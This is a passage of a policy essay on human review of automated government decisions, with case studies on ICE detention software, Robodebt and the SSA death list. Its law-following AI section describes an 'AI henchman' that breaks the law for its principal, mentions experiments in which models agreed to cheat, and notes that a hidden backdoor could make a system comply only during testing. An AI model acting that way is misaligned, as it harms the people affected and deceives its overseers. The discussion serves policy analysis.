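Automation may weaken that remedy too. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Law-Following AI*. A prison warden punishes a prisoner by forging a doctor's note to deny him his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner can't sue it, because it is not a "person" under the statute. If the state is also immune from suit, he has no claim against anyone.

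A defender of hierarchy can reply that Congress should close these gaps. It could let people sue the federal government when an AI system violates their rights, and require such systems to comply with court orders automatically. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter list both ideas as research questions. An agency could also publish every eligibility rule before applying it. Publication would work fairly well against the April rule, since a tenant's lawyer could take the text to court. It would help less against a secret order, or in a case like Mayor Adams's, where the judge could not make the government prosecute.

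Of the four effects of refusal, placing the check elsewhere preserves withholding if a court acts in time, and leaves a record if the agency publishes its rules. Outsiders have to do the noticing. The superior no longer has to find a replacement, because the order doesn't need anyone's cooperation. But the tenant would at least know to blame the agency head, because no clerk would have signed the decision. David Lat defended Sassoon's refusal partly on the same ground.

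### Approval before anyone uses the system

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in a written report before using it in high-stakes decisions. The proposal would prohibit some uses, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, however accurate the software became. For other uses, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how far to trust the algorithm. Trust would depend on rigorous tests and on access to the code and training data, and the standard would rise with the harm a wrong prediction could do.

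Green combines the two assessments to suggest who should decide:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, using the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, using the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

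Decisions about the housing benefit depend on income, so they need little discretion. Green would let the software make most of them if it passed its tests, and he warns that too much human involvement could make them worse. That advice is reasonable for an ordinary month, but in April it would leave few people who could notice the unlawful rule.

If the agency still wanted people to oversee the software, it would have to show that they could. Developers would first run laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and carry little risk, and then with the officials who would do the work. The agency could go ahead only if the results suggested that people could perform the planned oversight and that the algorithm improved their decisions. After deployment, it would have to monitor the officials, for instance by tracking overrides and checking whether the software was eroding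 their sense of moral agency. In his 2022 survey, Green found no policy that required such experiments before deployment.

An agency could extend this requirement to test refusal as well as accuracy by planting an unlawful rule among the test cases. A good result would prove little about whether reviewers would refuse under pressure at work. But if every reviewer missed the planted rule, the agency could hardly keep presenting them as a safeguard against such rules.

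In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the system until it has their approval. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments that want to use surveillance technology must report on its uses, effects and governance to the city council, which discusses the report at a public meeting before approving or rejecting the request. For state and federal agencies, he would adapt "notice and comment", the procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed regulation, takes public comments and explains how it responded. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) similarly proposes that the executive branch obtain congressional approval before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse.

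These two stages would also change who takes the blame. If an agency's leaders adopted a flawed system without evidence that their staff could oversee it, Green would not let them blame the staff when it failed.

His proposal has a timing problem, however. An agency could test its housing software honestly, win approval in January and then add the April rule. The approval might make the rule harder to challenge, since the agency could point to the public process behind its software. Green himself makes a similar complaint about human oversight.

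A supporter could answer that any new ground for a decision should need fresh approval. New York's short-lived LOADinG Act had a weaker version of this requirement: a new assessment, without public approval. But agencies change their settings often, and one that had to seek approval each time would soon ask for an exemption for routine updates, under which the April rule could pass as routine.

Public approval does not guarantee a lawful or decent system. Before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, 62 civil society organisations asked it to prohibit several uses of AI. According to Green, the proposal instead allowed most of these uses, labelling them "high-risk".

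Green's approach belongs to a tradition in democratic theory sometimes called institutionalised distrust. Democracies hold elections and allow appeals partly because people in office may be incompetent or self-interested, and citizens have more reason to trust institutions that plan for this. An agency taking this approach would assume that reviewers may lack the skill or the incentive to do the job. It could require written reasons from them, have a separate body check their work and publish the results. It could also rotate outside auditors so that they don't grow dependent on the organisations they audit, though rotation would remove auditors just as they had learned how a system worked.

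Another option is to replace the single reviewer with a panel, though its effect depends heavily on the voting rule. If three reviewers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of objecting to the April rule, and two must object to stop it, the chance of stopping it is about 22 per cent. If any one of them can stop it, the chance rises to about 66 per cent. But giving each reviewer a veto also blocks more lawful rules. If each has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a lawful rule by mistake, the panel will block about 14 per cent of lawful rules. A majority vote protects the agency from one reviewer's poor judgment, but it also allows two reviewers to outvote the only one who has read the statute properly.

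When an agency adopts a system, Green's procedure could supply three of the effects of refusal. Outsiders reading the report could notice an unlawful feature of the system, the agency could not proceed without approval, and the report and the objections to it would remain on record. Unlike a refusal, the procedure would not force a superior to look for a replacement. Once the system was running, whether anyone noticed a new rule would depend on the agency's monitoring.

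### Software that declines illegal instructions

*Law-Following AI* places the refusal in the system itself, so it is still there when the April rule arrives. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider AI agents that can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert, and contrast two ways of building a loyal one. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal, the person who gives it instructions, and is worth the risk. It may still obey many laws, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. A law-following AI also works for its principal but refuses to act illegally even when it would probably get away with it.

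Older proposals for law-abiding software usually had programmers translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and court decisions. They would have the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* describes as the proposal's central innovation. The duties would cover the most important laws, such as the core of constitutional and criminal law. Because the law is often uncertain, an agent could sometimes take an action that might turn out to be illegal.

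*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes its strongest case about government use of AI agents. Under its proposal, an agency would have to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it in a sensitive role. The test is whether the agent obeys the law even when someone instructs it not to. The experiments in which models mostly agreed to cheat suggest that developers can't assume a model will do this by default.

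A law-following system might compare the April rule with the statute, find no basis for it and decline all 10,000 cuts before any tenant lost money. If it had a 70 per cent chance of spotting the problem, it would block 7,000 cuts on average, whereas twenty clerks who each had a 5 per cent chance of refusing would block 500. But if copies of one model handle every file with the same instructions, they will probably all make the same mistake, so there would be about a 30 per cent chance that no cuts were blocked. With twenty clerks, the others might still notice a problem that one of them missed.

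The system would also refuse less than an official might, since officials sometimes refuse orders that are lawful but gravely wrong. *Law-Following AI* puts law ahead of ethics, arguing that elected legislatures have more right to set limits on AI than an AI company's employees do. A law-following system would therefore carry out a cruel eligibility rule that the legislature had properly enacted. Under an authoritarian government, it could become a tool of repression, a danger the paper leaves for further research.

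Even for unlawful orders, someone has to decide what the law means. If the system relied on its own reading, it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it across a whole agency. It could instead predict what a court would decide. That would work in April if the statute was clear, but some rules that bind the executive almost never reach a court. The designers would also have to stop the system from treating an action as lawful because the system could hide the evidence or persuade the president to issue a pardon.

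Legal opinions from the president's lawyers pose a harder problem. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. Suppose it approved the April rule. If the system had to accept that opinion, one memo would end its refusal. If the system could reject it, software would be overruling the president's lawyers, which defenders of hierarchy would find even harder to accept than a clerk's refusal. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether Congress could constitutionally require this.

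Letting judges make the final decision raises a different worry, because a single district judge's ruling might change how every government agent behaves. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. Much of this remains unsettled. More than forty scholars discussed the idea in August 2025, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions without presenting a consensus.

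Anyone who can retrain or replace the system can also remove its refusal. A developer might decline to make the change, but that stops the agency only if it needs the developer. Rozenshtein recounts that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about their future in government. He points out that Meta could not refuse, because anyone can run Llama without its help. Someone could also hide a "backdoor" in a system, so that it follows the law during testing but breaks it under certain conditions.

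*Law-Following AI* suggests some ways to make tampering harder. Congress could declare void any official action by an agent that had not passed its tests, or require the government to run its agents on chips that work only with certified systems. These measures would help only if an agency had to repeat the tests after every change and the certifying body was independent. Under the unitary executive theory, a certifier inside the executive branch would answer to the president whose orders the system might have to refuse.

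A law-following AI system could notice unlawful orders and withhold its help on a scale that no clerk could match. But its refusal would do much less to force an official to find a replacement. Bove lost seven lawyers over the Adams motion, whereas an agency head might need only a different model or a technician willing to change a setting. Whether a refusal left a record would depend on how the system was designed. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government AI could automatically report wrongdoing to Congress. If it also reported its refusals to Congress, an agency head who switched to a more obedient system would at least have to explain why.

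## How often reviewers overrule the system, and whether they catch its errors

Whether to leave the check with a reviewer or move it to courts, councils or the software depends partly on how reviewers use the power they already have. The easiest thing to measure is the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers reject or change, but it means little without data on how often the system was wrong.

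### How to read an override rate

Suppose the housing system decides 10,000 cases in a month and gets 500 wrong. The reviewers catch 200 of the wrong decisions (40 per cent) and mistakenly reject 190 of the 9,500 correct ones (2 per cent). They therefore override 390 decisions, or 3.9 per cent of the total, and are right in just over half of those overrides.

The reviewers leave 300 of the system's errors in place and add 190 new ones, so tenants receive 490 wrong decisions instead of 500. The review may still be worthwhile if the errors they caught were evictions and the ones they added were small overpayments, but it did harm if the reverse was true.

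Very different agencies could report the same rate:

| Agency | Wrong outputs | Caught | Sound outputs rejected | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 400 | 380 | 10 | 3.9% | 30 |
| The example above | 500 | 200 | 190 | 3.9% | 490 |
| Poor system, passive reviewers | 2,000 | 310 | 80 | 3.9% | 1,770 |

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they reject. The override rate is then *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. An agency normally knows only this total. To estimate *e*, *c* and *f*, someone has to work out the right answer in a sample of cases, including cases that the reviewers approved.

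Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. In the example, this means reviewers have to catch more than 38 per cent of the wrong decisions. As the software improves, reviewers have to perform better, because there are fewer errors to catch and more sound decisions to wrongly overrule. If only 100 outputs in 10,000 are wrong, the same reviewers will catch 40 of them and wrongly overrule 198 sound ones, which raises the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 258.

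A decision counts as wrong here only if it breaks the agency's own rules, so a reviewer who refused to approve the April cuts would appear in the statistics as rejecting correct decisions.

### Records from Poland, Spain and Catalonia

In 2014 the Polish government gave its job centres a scoring system for the unemployed. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the software used 24 pieces of information to place each person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. People in the third profile, around 30 per cent of the total, could expect very little. Clerks could reject the result. Early statistics indicated that they rejected just under one in a hundred, mostly because they had no time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors.

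Staff rarely overruled the system, even though many job centres were dissatisfied with it. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The rules made it difficult to change a person's category, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG.

Clerks may have been able to disagree with the system without formally overriding it. One interview question was about the main obstacle to finding work, and the clerk had to match the reply to one of 22 set answers. A clerk who wanted a different profile could presumably choose a different answer, which would not appear in any count of overrides. AlgorithmWatch reports that some decisions shifted to meet the unemployed person's expectations.

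An audit and a court challenge, rather than clerks' overrides, brought the system down. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since the scoring rules assessed women differently from men. The country's Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have set out in law what data the tool could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019. For about four years, clerks had been applying a system with an unconstitutional basis. They could change a person's profile but not the questionnaire's legal basis, and their override rate of under 1 per cent would not have revealed the problem.

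Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse will be abused again. They may overrule it, and are trained to do so when the evidence calls for it. Officials said police accept the score about 95 per cent of the time, according to a *New York Times* report in the AI Incident Database. Since 2007, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after VioGén assessed their risk. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk.

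These figures don't show whether officers should overrule the system more often. If four out of five women received one of those two scores, then 55 deaths out of 98 would be fewer than expected by chance, and the score would have separated higher-risk from lower-risk cases to some extent. The system seems to rank risk in roughly the right order, since about 8 per cent of the women it rated at negligible risk reported further harm, compared with 14 per cent of those at low risk. It is also unclear whether the officers who read those 55 files had grounds to raise the score. And a review of deaths leaves out the cases where an officer raised the score and the protection worked.

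Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, which scores inmates on 43 risk factors, such as their education, mental health and history of violence. An audit cited by Euronews (2024) found that it directly affected the cases of roughly 7,713 people as of 2022. The researcher Castillo Ocaranza describes the tool as the centrepiece of the process leading to a parole request, although it does not decide by itself. His research found it about as accurate as human experts, and usually more lenient.

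Defending RisCanvi, the Catalan government told the newspaper Ara that the tool's success rate was between 75 and 80 per cent. If that is right, officials who always followed it would be wrong in at least one case in five. But officials who are no more accurate than the tool would not reduce errors by overruling it more often unless they could tell which cases it had got wrong. They might replace its errors with their own, and because the tool is more lenient than they are, their errors would probably keep more people in prison.

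### Studies that could tell who was right

Staff on Allegheny County's child welfare hotline see a risk score when they decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Researchers could identify some scores that the tool had miscalculated, which gave them a rare chance to study how staff respond to its errors. In the favourable 2020 evaluation that Green acknowledges, staff appropriately overrode the tool in most of these cases. In particular, they avoided dismissing families whose risk the score had understated.

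This is the best field evidence that reviewers can catch errors like the mistaken identity in March, but it may not apply to reviewers who, unlike the hotline staff, see only the system's output and the data behind it.

In another American county, staff paid little attention to a similar tool. Because of a technical limitation in the county's case system, teams that screened child protection reports could see a risk score from 1 to 20 at their morning meetings but not at their afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this difference to compare how decisions changed in the mornings and in the afternoons, with about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023.

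Teams with access to the score became somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports, and more likely to choose the less intrusive of two procedures when they did investigate. The score made no measurable difference for higher-risk reports, and the effects faded after the first months. A supervisor and up to three caseworkers discussed each report, which may have weakened the score's influence. They also had good reason to rely on their own judgment, because the score was based on the family's past records and did not include the new allegation.

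Haim and Vaithianathan also describe a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in a similar setting. Staff with access to a predictive tool made more accurate decisions about when to intervene, and hospitals reported fewer injuries to children. These results are encouraging for the tool, but they don't show whether people improve the software's decisions, as a rule requiring human review assumes. To test that in a randomised trial, an agency would have to let the software decide a random share of cases alone, and few agencies would dare do that in child protection.

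Reviewers look worse in laboratory studies. Green's point that people tend to override software in the wrong cases rests partly on experiments in which the software's advice still made their predictions more accurate. Both findings can be true. Suppose a person is right 60 times in 100 alone, the software 75 times, and the person with the software's advice 70 times. The advice helped, but the person would have done better by accepting all of it. In some of these experiments, participants also used the advice in a racially biased way. Other research found that an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse.

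Reviewers with a high override rate can still miss many of a system's errors. Police in London who monitored a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Suppose that 20 of 100 matches were right. The officers would then have accepted 60 and rejected 40. That 40% override rate might look like vigilance, but even if they had accepted all 20 correct matches, two thirds of the matches they accepted would have been false.

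All of these studies concern systems that produce scores or matches. A language model that also writes out its reasons gives the reviewer more to check, but also a ready-made argument for agreeing, so these results may not apply to it, and reviewers could do better or worse.

### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, the law often lets it choose between detention, release on bond and release without bond. Since 2012 its officers have used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help make this decision. The tool rates each person's risk of absconding and danger to the public. At first it could also recommend detention, bond or release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. Officers and supervisors could reject its recommendation if they entered an explanation.

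The Obama administration hoped that the tool would nudge officers towards detaining fewer people. But it recommended release in only 0.6 per cent of cases between July 2012 and December 2013, and officials often overrode even those recommendations, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) examined 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016 and found that staff objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones.

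Shortly after the 2012 election, officers dissented in about 30 per cent of cases, even though they had to type an explanation each time. A year later the rate was a little over 15 per cent, and before the 2016 campaign it had fallen to about 4 per cent, though it then tripled as the election approached. The administration was also changing the tool to reduce dissent, and the tool went through 19 versions in those years, so the falling override rate alone does not show that officers were learning to trust it. Koulish and Calvo attribute the long decline to adjustments by both the officers and the administration.

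ICE then removed the tool's options to recommend bond or release. The tool's last bond recommendation in New York came on 13 February 2015 and its last reliable release recommendation on 5 June 2017. The Department of Homeland Security said it removed "release" to match an executive order, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The order, which President Trump signed early in his first term, called for an end to "catch and release".

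*Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020) analyses records from ICE's New York office, which the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained through a freedom of information request. Hausman did the analysis for the detainees' side in a lawsuit and had previously worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, but the figures are ICE's own. The table covers people whom the tool rated low risk on both counts. The split of 2017 and the last column were calculated by subtraction from his totals.

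| Period | Low-risk people | Tool recommended release | Released or offered bond | Detained despite a release recommendation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (from 7 January) | 151 | 56 | 85 | 0 |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 215 | 19 |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 30 | 49 |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 35 |
| 2017, to 5 June | 155 | 148 | 32 | 116 |
| 2017, from 6 June | 89 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
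| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the first five months of 2017 the software still recommended release for nearly all of these people, but staff overruled at least 116 of 148 release recommendations (78 per cent) and detained the people without bond. So the New York office had largely stopped releasing people before anyone changed the software, quite possibly because of the executive order. After the change, the share of low-risk people whom the office released or offered bond fell further, from 21 to 4 per cent.

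The 2018 detentions are also hard to blame on automation bias. The tool recommended detention for only 19 of the 163 low-risk people and left the other 144 to a supervisor, with no recommendation. ICE detained at least 139 of those 144.

However, the software did have an effect of its own. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared ICE's decisions just before and just after the change of June 2017. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent. The change was sudden, so a gradual shift in the kind of people ICE arrested could not easily explain the drop. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, partly because it also referred far fewer cases to supervisors.

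Officers followed its detention advice only slightly less often than before. When they did order a release, supervisors became more likely to reverse it.

Hausman also found that, before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. Criminal court judges who use similar tools are less one-sided. In one study he cites, judges overrode 12 per cent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations, the opposite of the pattern in which judges depart from the score mainly to detain people. He knows of no other setting in which officials almost never overrode advice to detain, and suggests that this may reflect ICE officers' lack of independence.

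A single override rate would have hidden all of this. An officer who always rejects "release" and always accepts "detain" will have a high override rate when the tool is lenient and a rate near zero when it is harsh, even though her behavior is the same.

### What the officers did with an unlawful policy

None of the studies of error-catching asked a reviewer to carry out an unlawful instruction. The New York records come much closer to that situation. Two detainees sued in 2020, alleging that the office had adopted an unannounced policy of detaining virtually everyone. On 31 March that year Judge Hellerstein, of the federal court in Manhattan, ordered the office to stop applying stricter standards than it had used before 6 June 2017. He wrote in *Velesaca v. Wolf* that the detainees were likely to prove that the policy existed, and that ICE accepted such a policy would be inconsistent with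 immigration law, at least without a public rule-making procedure. In its defence, ICE denied having such a policy.

ICE argued that it decided each case individually because a supervisory officer made the final decision after using the tool. It also cited a rise in how often staff departed from the tool's recommendation, though nearly everyone it arrested stayed in detention. Hellerstein replied that ICE's argument did not explain why refusals of release had soared.

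On this evidence, ICE's reviewers did not refuse to apply the new policy. If many officers had objected to it, their rejections of recommendations to detain should have jumped in June 2017, but Hausman found only a slight increase.

It is still a weak test of whether reviewers would refuse an unlawful order. Most of these officers had been rejecting release recommendations for years, so the policy required what many of them already preferred. It was also difficult for an individual officer to see that the law was being broken. An officer may lawfully detain a particular person after considering the case, but deciding against everyone in advance was unlawful. That became visible only when someone counted thousands of decisions, whereas the April rule contradicts the statute in every file. ICE's spreadsheets also record only decisions, so they would not show whether an officer complained to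 a superior or asked for a transfer.

The same agency provides the clearest case of reviewers using overrides to defeat a more lenient policy. Officers objected so often to low-risk ratings that the Obama administration kept rewriting the tool to suit them. Nobody had to resign, and the pressure worked because so many officers pushed in the same direction. A required reviewer's veto therefore protects people only as far as her own views do. If reviewers as a group are harsher than the policy, giving them more power to overrule it will make the results harsher.

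Later review produced very different results. According to Hellerstein's summary of the detainees' complaint, immigration judges released about 40 per cent of detained people on bond after a full hearing. The judges may have seen a different mix of cases, and they heard from the detainees' lawyers. Detainees waited weeks or months for these hearings, and some could have lost a job or a home by then.

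The parties settled in 2022. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reported that ICE still denied ever having had a no-release policy but agreed to consider each person's release individually. Officers had to be trained on the settlement's terms and complete paperwork on every assessment, according to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, an account by the detainees' lawyers at The Bronx Defenders. Rules on human oversight usually prescribe much the same measures.

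They made no visible difference. Newsday reported that between March 2022 and February 2025 the New York office released 0.8 per cent of the people covered and set bond for another 0.4 per cent, even less than before the settlement. On 7 August 2025 Hellerstein ordered ICE to comply and to draw up a plan with the detainees' lawyers. One of those lawyers told City Limits that everyone who passed through the office was getting a "rubber stamp".

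## Whether a reviewer has the time, the authority and the protection to say no

The New York officers may have agreed with the policy they carried out. A reviewer who disagrees with a policy needs enough time to notice that a decision follows it, the power to stop that decision, and some confidence that she will keep her job if she does.

### Less than two minutes a file

Suppose a system produces 12,000 outputs a week and an agency employs ten reviewers, who each work 35 hours. Even if they spend every working hour on review, they have only 105 seconds per case. A reviewer may be able to compare two dates of birth in that time, but not read a statute, call an employer or consider why so many of the people losing a benefit have recently appealed.

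The reviewers could divide their time more sensibly by spending twenty minutes on each of the 240 most doubtful cases, which would still leave 83 seconds for each of the others. But if the software picks the doubtful cases, it will pick those where its data are weak. It would not pick cuts under the April rule against tenants who had appealed, because the record of the appeal is clear.

A random sample would work better against such a rule. One reviewer could spend her week on 70 files, at half an hour each, which would leave her colleagues about ten seconds less for each case. If the April rule produced one output in ten, the chance that her sample would include none of these cuts would be less than one in a thousand.

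The system's default for files that nobody reaches also matters. A reviewer who needs six minutes to reject a cut and type her reasons can reject 350 of her 1,200 files in a week. The other 850 tenants keep their money for now if the system holds each cut until someone approves it, but lose it if cuts go out unless someone rejects them. Holding every decision, however, would hurt people waiting for a first payment.

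Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference on 21 October 2026 that a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of US Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping people in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, which leaves the adult responsible for the consequences.

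Both men work in IT, and they were talking about software agents and network security rather than benefit decisions. Rojas's view also differs from the stated policy of USDA, which still describes human judgment and oversight as essential to everything it does with AI.

The cuts he complained about are real. USDA's staff fell from 110,384 to 90,078 by mid-June 2025, according to the inspector general's figures in Clayton's *USDA's Staffing Cuts Detailed* (2025). A year later, Bednar's *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) put the workforce at just over 74,000, though the two counts may not cover the same employees. The department's conservation service had 8,882 employees in June 2026, down from an average of 10,698 from 2020 to 2025. One short-staffed office was overlooking crucial steps in verifying farmers' practices, according to Farm Policy News' *Farmers Struggling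 to Get Services from Depleted USDA Workforce*. Elsewhere, AIP reported that federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026.

None of these figures is a count of the people who review AI outputs. But if the agency in the example lost two of its ten reviewers and kept the same caseload, the time for each case would fall from 105 seconds to 84.

### What Robodebt removed

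Australia's Department of Human Services dealt with a similar shortage of time by removing the human check. Its Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, and demanded repayment from people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The department had long compared the income people declared with what employers reported to the tax office. When the two differed, a compliance officer used to check the file. The department checked about 20,000 files a year this way, choosing those where an overpayment seemed most likely, according to barnoldlaw (2023), a law blog.

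By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. If a proper check took three hours, which is only a guess, the department would have needed about 1,700 officers to check them all.

The scheme averaged people's earnings, a serious flaw that an officer's check could have caught. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year, her earnings come to 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden an income while on benefits. An officer who asked for her payslips would have seen at once that she owed nothing.

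The Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme found that the decision to remove human intervention was "a key factor in the harm it did", as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports. The government counted more than 500,000 victims. Robodebt wasn't technically an AI system, as a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out, so it is more relevant to the loss of staff checks than to the kind of software that replaced them.

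Staff noticed the problem and objected. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014, when the scheme was only a proposal, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). According to testimony published by Riotact (2023), a former employee told the Commission that she and her colleagues had recognised "from day one" that averaging was illegal and unfair. In January 2017 the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff by email that it had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, replied that Campbell was being misled. Taylor and other public servants later told the Commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously, according to The Canberra Times.

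Some of the government's own lawyers had doubts too. *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) puts much of the blame on the heads of in-house legal divisions, who did not pass those doubts on. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies have draft legal advice finalised within three months of receiving it or record why not. That recommendation matters for any scheme in which a reviewer suspends a disputed rule until the legal office answers, because without a deadline the office can avoid giving an awkward answer by never finishing its advice.

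These objections didn't slow the notices, which no longer depended on the people who objected. Under the old system, an officer who thought a debt was unfounded could presumably have declined to raise it, but Taylor could only write to her boss. The scheme ended after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. But keeping more staff in the process might not have been enough, since the scheme's first version was manual.

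The consequences for officials came much later. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service code of conduct a total of 97 times (Wong, 2024, *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music*). In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One of the two had intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015, while the proposal for cabinet was being prepared.

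Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations would help objections have some effect. The commission called for better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, for publication of the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and for a body to audit them. It also wanted tribunals' first-instance decisions on social security published when they reached significant conclusions of law, so that a ruling for one person could help others. The government also created thousands of permanent posts, which Bill Shorten, its minister for government services, described as putting "the 'human' back into human services", according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023).

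### Two hundred officials or five reviewers

Replacing many officials with a few reviewers makes it less likely that anyone will refuse. Suppose each person independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful instruction. The chance that at least one of 200 officials refuses is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. With five reviewers it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent.

The average number of cases refused is the same with 200 officials as with five reviewers, which weakens this seemingly strong argument for keeping the 200. If there are 12,000 cases, the 200 officials have 60 each, and on average four of them will refuse, which blocks 240 cases. If five reviewers share the same cases, they have 2,400 each. Nine times in ten none of them refuses, but when one does, she blocks 2,400 cases, so the long-run average is again 240.

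Somebody is much more likely to object in the larger group. But the objection helps the other 11,760 people only if it becomes known or the superior struggles to replace the objector. A manager can hand four officials' files to 196 colleagues without much trouble. A small team has some advantage here because the agency loses a fifth of its capacity if one of five reviewers refuses.

Nor are refusals independent. Colleagues talk to each other, and they read the same legal advice. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the agency's lawyers produce an opinion so reassuring that nobody refuses, and that otherwise each person has a 4 per cent chance of refusing. The average is still 2 per cent, but the advantage of numbers is smaller:

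| People who must act | Cases each | Average cases refused | At least one refusal, if independent | At least one refusal, with the shared legal opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 240 | 98% | 50% |
| 10 | 1,200 | 240 | 18% | 17% |
| 5 | 2,400 | 240 | 10% | 9% |

A shared influence can also lead people to refuse, as when one open refusal encourages others. But nobody can know how many of the seven lawyers in the Adams case would have resigned if Danielle Sassoon had complied.

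### The Social Security list

In April 2025 one part of the US Social Security Administration (SSA) refused to record more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead, and another part did it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had sent the agency the list. Banks, employers and landlords consult the agency's Death Master File, so a person on it can lose access to wages, bank accounts and benefits almost overnight. The White House said that removing the financial incentive to stay would encourage illegal immigrants to "self-deport", but the people listed were in the country legally, according to AP's *What we know about the Social Security Administration* (2025).

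Jeremiah Schofield, then a senior executive at SSA, said in a sworn declaration that his office refused to make the entries because it had no evidence that anyone on the list had died. A lawyer in the agency's general counsel's office told him the request was illegal, and his supervisor, Doris Diaz, agreed. Two Democratic senators attached the declaration to a letter seeking answers from a former official (Blumenthal and Warren, 2026).

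While Schofield's office was looking for a lawful alternative, the chief information officer, Scott Coulter, had someone in his office enter the deaths. Coulter had joined the agency as a member of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) team.

Some of Coulter's staff had planned to check the list first, which they expected to take at least a few days. According to Schofield's lawyers, who also drew on anonymous sources inside the agency, Coulter told the staff that the White House was calling him and he wanted the dates added that day. He threatened to give the job to a DOGE employee, although a court order at the time restricted DOGE's access to such data. The staff finished overnight and flagged about 40 records whose details did not match.

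Those employees were doing the March reviewer's job of looking for mistaken identities. As far as anyone at the agency knew, everyone on the list was alive, but they found fault with less than 1 per cent of it.

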